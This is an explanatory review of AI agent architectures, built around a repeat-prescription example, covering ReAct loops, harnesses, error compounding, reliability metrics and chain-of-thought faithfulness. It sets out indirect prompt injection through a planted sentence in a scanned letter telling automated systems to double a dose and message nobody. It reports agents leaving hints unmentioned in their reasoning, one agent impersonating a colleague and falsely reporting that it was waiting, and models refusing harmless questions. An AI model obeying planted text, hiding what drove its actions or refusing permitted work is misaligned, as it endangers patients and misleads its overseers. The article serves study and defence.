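# How AI agent architectures trade flexibility, interpretability, scalability and robustness

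## What an agent architecture is and which properties it trades

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out, usually through software tools such as a database query or a web browser. Its architecture is the arrangement of parts that choose, check and carry out those actions. Architectures differ in what picks the next action, how much the designer fixes beforehand, and what controls apply before a proposed action takes effect. Each choice strengthens some properties and weakens others. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, planning is done by deterministic modules, which engineers can verify but which adapt poorly. At the other end, a large language model (a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next) does the planning, which makes the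 agent adaptable but hard to predict.

The notion of an agent predates language models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, and defines an agent by a loop in which the system interacts with its environment to pursue a goal. This definition excludes a chatbot answering a single question and a script that runs the same steps regardless of the results. Current usage is often narrower. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), people now largely reserve "agent" for systems in which a model decides which actions to take and in what order, and call a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls. The broader definition is better for comparing designs because several of them fix part of the sequence and leave the rest to a model.

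### An example: repeat prescriptions

Suppose a doctors' surgery uses an agent to handle repeat prescriptions. A patient asks for another three months of metformin, a diabetes drug. The agent reads the request and the patient's record, checks whether metformin interacts badly with anything else the patient takes, and then either writes an order for the pharmacy or messages a clinician. The surgery wants an agent because most requests are routine, but a few are not, and a wrong order can harm somebody before anyone looks at it.

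Two disturbances can disrupt this agent. In the first, the record contains a scanned letter, apparently from a hospital, into which somebody has typed a sentence telling automated systems to double the dose and message nobody. Planting text like this is called indirect prompt injection, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) treats it as a central security threat to agents, which have to take in untrusted material and then act on it. The second disturbance involves no attack. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so a prescriber wants a recent kidney test before renewing it, but the record doesn't contain one. Nothing in the record marks the test as missing, so the agent will notice only if something in its design makes it check.

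### The agent loop

At step $t$ the agent holds a history $h_t$, the list of everything it has observed and done so far. A policy, meaning a rule or a trained network, maps that history to a probability for each available action, and the agent takes one of them, $a_t$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$. The agent appends both to the history and begins again:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

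For the prescription agent, $h_1$ contains the surgery's instructions and the patient's request. The first action might be to open the record, and the first observation would then be the record, including the scanned letter. A later action calls the interaction checker. The run ends when the agent writes an order or sends a message. The run's trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and actions.

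*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the policy works from the history because the agent cannot see the true state of the world. The agent can see a report on the patient's kidneys, or that there is no report, but it cannot see the kidneys themselves. Anything that enters the history can therefore affect every later action. In an agent built on a language model, the history is typically one long text, so the policy receives the surgery's instructions and the planted sentence as part of the same text.

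Practical loops add checks and limits. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a version in which the policy only proposes actions. Verifiers accept or reject each proposal, and the tool runs only what they accept. Alenezi's generic loop also limits the number of steps, and an agent that reaches the limit stops and escalates.

### The model and the harness

The next action of an agent built on a language model depends on both the model, which takes in and puts out text, and the harness, or scaffold, which is everything else. Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six parts: an interface that receives observations, a manager that selects what goes into the model's input, a control loop, an interface that sends out actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) expresses an agent's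 overall policy as a function of a model policy and a scaffold policy. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can therefore behave quite differently.

*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formal definition that lists how this happens. A harness can filter what the model observes, withhold some actions, block a proposed action before it runs, rewrite the history after a failure, and determine what the log keeps. At the surgery, a harness that trims long records might remove the laboratory page, and then even an excellent model could not tell whether the patient had been tested. But if the harness blocks every metformin order that lacks a kidney result from the past year, the agent cannot renew the drug for the untested patient, even if the model badly misreads the record.

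It is easy to blame the wrong part of an agent system for a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a public collection of failed runs in which human annotators had named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. In 26 of 58 runs of the hand-crafted system Magentic-One, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Labels that name a responsible agent cannot record this kind of failure.

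### Five families of architecture

What decides the next step? The answer sorts most designs into five families.

In a single language-model loop, the model reads the history at every step and then decides what to do next. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described an influential form of this loop, in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. The prescription agent in this form has four tools, some instructions and no fixed order of work.

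In a planner-executor system, a planner lists the subtasks, and other components carry them out and return feedback. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the planner revising the plan and delegating again until it has the desired result. The surgery's planner might list "read record, check kidney result, check interactions, decide" before it has opened the letter.

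Cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, run a fixed decision cycle over explicit memories, goals and rules. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes ACT-R as a framework for modelling human cognition. Belief-desire-intention agents, which commit to a plan and reconsider it under stated conditions, belong to the same family.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes decisions using a policy it has learned by trial and error to earn reward. Arunkumar and colleagues observe that such agents do very well on specific control tasks but need a lot of data for each new one. This family of agents is now less distinct, because developers also train language models by reinforcement learning.

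Hybrid architectures split the decision, typically by having a learned model propose an action and a set of rules or a separate checker approve or block it, as with the block on metformin orders above. Alenezi reports that production systems increasingly take this form, with a language model breaking down the task and symbolic constraints limiting what the tools may do.

Real systems mix these families. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes modern agents as combinations of building blocks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found the plain loop of action and observation in nine of them. Claude Code and Codex add a coordinator on top of that loop to hand work to other agents. Of the 257 agent-security papers whose agent design *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) could classify, 40.1% used a single monolithic agent,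 32.3% a planner and executor, and 21.0% a hybrid. These percentages count papers, not agents in use. A family name is therefore best read as describing one decision inside a system, since a product may follow a plan from one subtask to the next and run a free loop within each.

### The four properties, and reliability

Flexibility is how wide a range of tasks and unexpected situations an agent can handle without being rebuilt. Robustness is how well its performance holds up under rewording, faults, changed conditions or attack. The two are easily confused, but improving one can weaken the other. For example, a script that reads only the coded fields of a record can't be misled by the scanned letter, but if the letter is genuine, the script misses the news that the hospital has stopped the drug.

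Interpretability is how far a person can find out why the agent acted. It covers three things that do not always occur together. The first is a readable mechanism. For example, a clinician can read a rule that forbids metformin orders without a recent kidney result and know what will happen before any patient asks. The second is a readable trajectory, a record of one run that a person can follow afterwards. Yao and colleagues claimed this advantage for ReAct, arguing that people can inspect the written reasoning to see the basis of an action. The third is a faithful trajectory, in which the written reasoning reflects what actually caused the action. If the agent writes "no interactions found, dose adjusted on hospital advice" when the planted sentence tipped the decision and the interaction check played no part, the log is readable but not faithful, and a clinician who relies on it will look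 for the fault in the wrong place.

Scalability also has several parts. It describes how performance, cost and effort change as tasks get longer and as the number of tools, agents or domains grows. Each new domain may require new engineering. For example, a rule-based prescription agent might process a million requests cheaply but take months to extend to referral letters. A language-model loop might need only a page of new instructions to handle those letters, but start picking the wrong tool once it has two hundred to choose from.

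Reliability is broader than any of these properties. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow its components from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering: consistent behaviour across repeated runs, robustness, predictable failure, and limited harm from failures. All four differ from average success. Suppose two prescription agents each get 95 requests in 100 right. One fails only on patients without a kidney test, and flags its doubt each time. The other fails on patients at random and occasionally doubles a dose. A benchmark that reports only average success would score them equally, but a surgery could work with the first and should not use the second. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, so a good score is no evidence of how an agent would handle the planted letter. For systems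 that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability.

### How errors compound over a long task

Of the four kinds of scaling, task length has the simplest mathematics. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is then $p^n$. At 0.99 per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 0.999 it completes about 90%. Turned round, the formula gives the length at which the agent succeeds with probability $s$:

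$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent has even odds of completing about 69 steps without an error if its accuracy per step is 0.99, and about 693 steps if it is 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a short test would hardly detect, therefore lets the agent complete a task ten times as long with the same odds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point in general form, but also shows that language models' accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task, as the calculation assumes it does.

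Early evidence from whole tasks seemed to fit a simple model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, plotted agents' success on 170 tasks against the time humans needed for them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per human minute explained the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The best agent at the time succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The model predicts 80% success at 19 minutes, and the difference is within the noise. Those lengths are long out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Ord took the constant-failure model's fit as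 indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he holds that the risk of failure probably falls as a run proceeds. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish this. If easy and hard tasks each have their own constant risk, their average curve flattens with length exactly as it would if risk fell during every run. The same curve can even occur when risk rises within each task.

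To study the risk within a task, Zhao had two open models carry out the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. In all four preregistered experiments, average accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer task. The longer task also had longer lists, which accounted for the largest part of the drop. The task was synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ in office work, but $p$ evidently depends on the task around the step as well as on the model.

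Recovery makes the formula wrong in the other direction, because an agent that notices a mistake and repairs it can still succeed. Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an undetected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, the figure rises to about 60%. Reaching 60% without recovery would require cutting the chance of contamination from 3% to roughly 0.6% per step. The numbers are illustrative, but the benefit of recovery explains why so much of agent design concerns checking.

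Agents tend to recover poorly from their own failures in tests. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) put agents that operate a computer back into their own failed runs, without any hint that something was wrong. Frontier models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rescued 21.7% to 23.7% of these runs, although GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start. An agent's own failures are a hard sample because they exclude the tasks it can do easily, and stronger models have appeared since.

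The difficulty seems to be noticing the error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems, and the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover. In another trajectory they discuss, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

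The missing kidney test can produce such an error. If the prescription agent assumes at its third step that the patient's kidneys are healthy, it may then check interactions and calculate the dose correctly, and write an otherwise flawless order for a drug the patient should not have. Before the order is sent, checking the laboratory results would be enough to correct this. Afterwards, the surgery has to contact the pharmacy or the patient, and restoring the agent to an earlier state does not do that.

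## A single language model choosing each step

In the simplest agent built on a language model, the model chooses every action, one at a time, until it declares the task finished. The harness does not impose a plan. Yao and colleagues named this pattern ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". In *Position*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) call it the default architecture for language-model agents but argue against using it to browse the web.

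### The ReAct loop, step by step

A working version needs only a few lines of program:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, request]
repeat at most 30 times:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply has no tool call: return reply
    result = run(reply.tool_call)
    history = history + [reply, result]
hand the task to a person
```

At the start of each pass, the harness joins the instructions, the tool descriptions, the request and the history of the run so far into one text. The model reads this text and writes a reply, which usually contains some reasoning and then a tool call, a short structured passage naming a tool and its arguments. The model can't run the tool itself, so the harness runs it and adds the result to the history as an observation before the next pass. The run stops when the model replies without calling a tool or when it reaches the limit.

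The novelty of ReAct was to treat reasoning as one more kind of action. If $A$ is the set of actions the tools offer and $L$ is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from the larger set $\hat{A} = A \cup L$. A piece of text, which the paper calls a thought, changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the history:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, \hat{a}_t), \qquad \hat{a}_t \in L$$

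The model's thought becomes part of its input on the next pass, so a thought such as "the record is open, now check interactions" can keep a long task on course. A later section discusses whether a written thought reflects what really caused the next action.

The original experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, with a few handwritten example runs in its input and a simple tool for searching Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly. The same model scored 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts and 29.4% when it reasoned without tools. ReAct scored highest on the fact-checking test FEVER, with 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. These differences are modest, but the methods failed in different ways. In a hand-labelled sample from HotpotQA, invented facts caused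 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures came mainly from faulty reasoning (47%), including repeating earlier thoughts and actions, and from searches that returned nothing useful (23%).

ReAct made larger gains on two interactive tests. It beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in a simulated shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its tests, performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the example runs resembled the new task, and interleaving thoughts with actions contributed nothing. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could reduce the agent's performance.

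This criticism applies more to prompting by example than to the loop. Almost all the models that Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested in *τ-bench* (2024) could call tools natively, without handwritten example runs to copy.

### The prescription agent in the loop

Suppose the surgery's agent has four tools, which let it open a record, check interactions, write an order and message a clinician. On a routine request for metformin, the model first opens the record and finds the patient's other drugs and a normal kidney result from March. It then calls the interaction checker, which finds no problem. It writes the order, reads the confirmation and ends the run with a short note. The run takes four model calls and three tool calls, in a sequence that no programmer specified.

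If the kidney test is missing, the loop has no observation to react to, so the next step depends on whether the model's output mentions the test anyway. If it writes "metformin needs a recent kidney result" before its next action, it will search the laboratory page, find nothing and message a clinician. Otherwise, it will go on to the interaction checker and then to the order. The same model may take either path on different runs, even for the same patient.

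The first tool call returns the scanned letter with the rest of the record. The history then contains the surgery's instructions, the patient's request, the list of drugs and the planted sentence about doubling the dose. The model reads all of it and chooses the next action. It may recognise the sentence as an attack and alert a clinician, but it may also write a well-formed order for twice the dose. The pharmacy's system would reject that order only if the dose exceeded a limit.

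### Flexibility and prompt injection have the same source

The loop is flexible because any observation can change the next step. If the letter is genuine and the hospital has stopped the metformin, the agent can abandon the renewal and tell the clinician why, even though nobody wrote a rule for hospital letters. It can also correct a misspelt drug name, try another search when one returns nothing, or ask the patient which of two tablets they mean. Piet and colleagues attribute much of the loop's popularity for web agents to this flexibility. The loop needs little engineering for each site and works with websites built for people.

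Prompt injection exploits the same feature. The attacker puts text somewhere the agent is likely to read, such as a product review, an email or a scanned letter. A tool that is working correctly returns that text, and the harness adds it to the history. The model reads it before choosing its next action, which the harness runs with the agent's permissions. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a system that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. Because the agent already has access to the surgery's computers, the attacker doesn't need to break into them.

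Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, so a pharmacy database can store the words "delete all records" in a comment field without deleting anything. In a ReAct loop, the model receives both as text and has to infer from context which passages to follow. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in outside material, and they add monitors and sandboxes that can block suspicious actions. Piet and colleagues consider these defences valuable but incomplete, because the model still reads the untrusted text when it chooses an action.

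They distinguish two goals an attacker may have. In control-flow hijacking, the agent abandons its task and does something else, such as emailing the patient's record to a stranger. In outcome manipulation, it continues its task but produces the result the attacker wants, such as a doubled dose. Their threat model excludes deception that would fool a person equally well, such as a forged letter in which a consultant appears to recommend a higher dose. It includes the sentence addressed to automated systems, which works only because a model is reading it.

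Better tools alone don't solve the problem. Piet and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent with a reliable, well-documented function for fetching reviews. The function works as described, but a review may contain instructions that lead the agent to add something to the user's basket when the user asked only for a summary. Although each call is valid, the agent fails because the model chooses the second call after reading the result of the first. Planning the calls before reading any untrusted text can prevent this, but it makes the agent less flexible, as the next section explains.

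### Long histories, rising costs and endless loops

Because the model rereads the history at every step, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. Suppose the first input contains $c_0$ tokens (the word fragments that models read and that providers charge for) and each step adds $d$ more. Over $n$ steps, the model reads a total of

$$n c_0 + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, a 10-step run reads 65,000 tokens and a 100-step run reads 5.15 million. The longer run has ten times as many steps and costs about 79 times as much to read. Providers can store the computation for the unchanged beginning of a text and charge less for it, which softens the increase, but the history still grows.

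Eventually it may exceed the longest input the model accepts. The harness then has to drop or summarise something, and either can cause errors. For example, if an agent is working through a backlog of requests and the harness replaces its early steps with "record reviewed, no problems found", later steps have no record of whether the review covered kidney function. A summary can also preserve an injection. If the model condenses the planted letter into "dose to be doubled", the instruction survives without the suspicious wording that might have exposed it.

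Some runs grow without making progress. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a step in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and receives the same observation, so the step adds no information. In one example, an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so it received the same coordinates each time. The definition also covers some sensible waiting. If an agent checks twice whether a laboratory result has arrived and receives an identical "not yet" both times, the second check is a loop. A later check that returns the result is not, because the observation is new. A harness can detect these loops by comparing each call and its result with earlier ones.

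Such a check misses an agent that keeps rewording its search and getting slightly different pages. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) studies code that allows this to go on indefinitely. In one open-source application, the program keeps running as long as the model's reply contains another tool call. Each web search lengthens the history, and no effective limit ends the run. Relying only on the model to end the run is therefore a design fault, even if the model usually stops in time.

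A cap on steps or spending limits the damage. Yao and colleagues allowed ReAct seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, because more steps didn't improve the results. If ReAct had no answer by then, they could fall back on reasoning without tools. The surgery would also have to decide what happens when its agent hits the limit. If the agent stops before writing an order, somebody still has to handle the request. If it stops after writing the order but before sending a warning about it, the surgery has an order that no clinician has seen.

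### From a single shell tool to a full product

A minimal harness around this loop gives the model one tool, a shell, which runs any command on a computer and returns the output as text. An engineer can read all of the harness's code in a few minutes, and the history contains all of the model's input. The agent can also attempt anything the computer's software allows. At the surgery, it could write its own database queries to extract results from the record system, so nobody would have to build a tool for that.

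That freedom leaves the harness with little it can check. A dedicated tool for writing orders has labelled fields for the patient, drug and dose, so a few lines of code can reject a dose above the permitted range. A shell command that sends the same order is free text and may start another program whose effects don't appear in the command. Piet and colleagues find the same difficulty in browsers, where a click at given coordinates may open a product page, complete a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page.

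A full product harness adds software for each of the six parts that Guo and colleagues distinguish. It might select which documents to give the model, compress old history, offer specialised tools, save the state so that work can resume after a crash, test results and request human approval for risky actions. These additions can help a great deal. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, which repaired substantially more real software faults after its developers redesigned the interface through which the model used a computer, while keeping the model fixed. A later section compares harnesses.

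The extra components also make an agent harder to understand. When a run goes wrong, an engineer has to consider whether the model chose badly, the harness left out a document, a summary omitted a fact or an automatic retry repeated an action. Guo and colleagues describe an opposite trend, in which developers train planning, tool use and recovery into the model itself. They expect this to change what the harness does, but they still expect agents to need one.

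### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A loop that leaves every choice to a model can take a different path each time it runs, so one successful test says little about the next attempt. The τ-bench study introduced a measure for this. Its agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline, following a written policy, and a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the study estimates the chance that $k$ runs would all succeed as

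$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits programming problems, where a test can pick out a good answer from several attempts. For a surgery, pass^k is more suitable because each run may send a real order.

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on a task in all eight runs, was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. These scores are now of historical interest, but the measure has since been used more widely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer and adds a paired statistical test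 that shows whether a change made an agent more or less reliable on particular tasks.

Recent agents still don't reliably repeat their successes. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of 48 analytical tasks. The model succeeded at least once on 54% of the tasks and on all three attempts on 31%.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability and several other aspects of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

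Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero where they could. They then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, and with changed data formats. The paraphrases imitated hurried users' typing errors, abbreviations and missing punctuation. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

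The researchers measure outcome consistency by averaging $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Two prescription agents can both average 80% success but differ in consistency. Suppose one has an 80% chance of success on every request. Its true consistency is $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and it gets a given request right five times in a row with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If the other always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the remaining 20%, its consistency is 1.0, and it gets all five runs right on 80% of requests.

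If the runs are independent and have no side effects, the surgery can run the variable agent five times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 94% of the time. Repeated runs don't help with the agent that always fails on the same requests, but if those requests share a visible feature, such as a missing kidney test, the surgery can send them to a clinician.

Estimates from five runs are slightly too high. The variable agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 instead of zero. Earlier published scores were too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains that the original formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Several readers spotted the mistake, and the final version of the study corrects it.

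Robustness to faults and to rewording compares accuracy under each disturbance with ordinary accuracy $\text{Acc}_0$:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0}, 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0}, 1\right)$$

A poor agent can get a high score. An agent that stays at 20% when users rephrase their requests scores 1, while one that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

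Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches success. The researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence. For each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ answers, they compare the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with the share of successes $\bar{y}_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|$$

If the prescription agent reports 90% confidence on every request and gets 80% right, it scores 0.9. Despite this good score, a clinician couldn't use the agent's confidence to decide which orders to check, because every order has the same confidence. A second measure, discrimination, shows whether confidence helps separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

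The main finding is that over 24 months, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales are not directly comparable because even a weak agent can score high on reliability by failing consistently, so the separate measures are more informative.

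Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults were injected into 20% of tool calls, but the test was mild. In the code printed in the paper, the program around each tool makes up to three recovery attempts before reporting an error. Given the probabilities in that code, only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to deal with. The result suggests that agents can handle brief interruptions, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a longer outage, such as a laboratory system that stays down all morning.

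Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. The agents' scores for prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, and several models lost much of their accuracy on GAIA when the instructions were phrased casually. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less harm in the airline tasks because they allow only a few valid actions. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead to a different search and change the rest of the run. The loop can follow any observation, which is a likely reason for the difference, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

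Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to attempt a task. Some of the smaller models' advantage may come from failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for an agent that succeeded about half the time. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to learn what a normal trajectory looks like.

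Calibration improved markedly in recent models, but discrimination didn't improve reliably. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54 for discrimination, which is close to guessing. A surgery using an agent like that could estimate how many orders would be wrong, but not which ones.

The study's main limitation is that it used only one harness per benchmark, a ReAct-style loop for GAIA and a simple tool-calling loop for τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other harnesses could produce quite different profiles. Their own audit found that the GAIA harness had failed on every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because of a missing software import, and had let agents reach the correct answers in a stored file and on public websites. The final results come after repairs, but they still describe models working in these particular loops. Setting the temperature to zero may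 also make the models look steadier than they would be in use.

### Consistency without tools or a harness

Part of this inconsistency comes from the model itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on their own, without tools, on simple questions such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants. The test includes a family only if at least three of four people answered its original question correctly.

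Every model answered each question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
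| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer must be right. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall. The absolute scores exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already defeated some model. Individual human answers to the original questions were right 90.8% of the time.

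With 97.8% accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time if its errors were random. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, which means that its errors cluster on particular questions. The prescription agent also always fails on the same requests, but GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are harder to anticipate. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four questions, so it had the skill but failed to apply it to one picture or wording. A surgery that tested its agent on a few typical requests could easily miss such a case.

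Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same one wrong. Asking a second model to check the answer may therefore help less than the models' separate error rates suggest.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its chance of a perfect family by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. For the prescription agent, even a genuine scanned letter is a risk, because the model may misread the dose and further reasoning in the loop will not recover the correct number.

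## Whether written reasoning and internal readings explain an agent's actions

A ReAct-style agent writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, but this text may leave out the factor that decided an action. The action also depends on much computation that never becomes text, and developers have mostly trained models to reason towards good answers, not to report what caused their decisions.

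### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers can test faithfulness by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then answers the same question with an added hint that points to a wrong option, for instance a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the test counts the hint as the cause. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

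$$F = \frac{N_{\text{acknowledged}}}{N_{\text{influenced}}}$$

where the denominator counts the answers that switched to the hinted option and the numerator counts those whose reasoning admits it.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied this design to two models, using questions from two tests of academic knowledge and six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

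Both models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, the newest from early 2026, and collected 10,276 answers that a written hint had changed. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more:

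| What the hint tells the model | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

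The scanned letter at the surgery most resembles the professor hint, since it appeals to a hospital's authority. But 53.9% is an unreliable estimate of the chance that the agent's log would mention the letter, because the figure depends heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 produced these rates by judging whether the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a cheaper method that searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to three other models. The professor hint had the highest rate under that method, 97.3%. The phrase search probably counted reasoning that mentioned the professor in passing but credited the answer to something else.

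DeepSeek-R1 shows the same sensitivity. It scored 74.8% in Young's test, so it did not acknowledge the hint in about one in four of its changed answers. That score is nearly double Anthropic's figure, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. Faithfulness rates can therefore hardly be compared between studies, though they can be compared within one.

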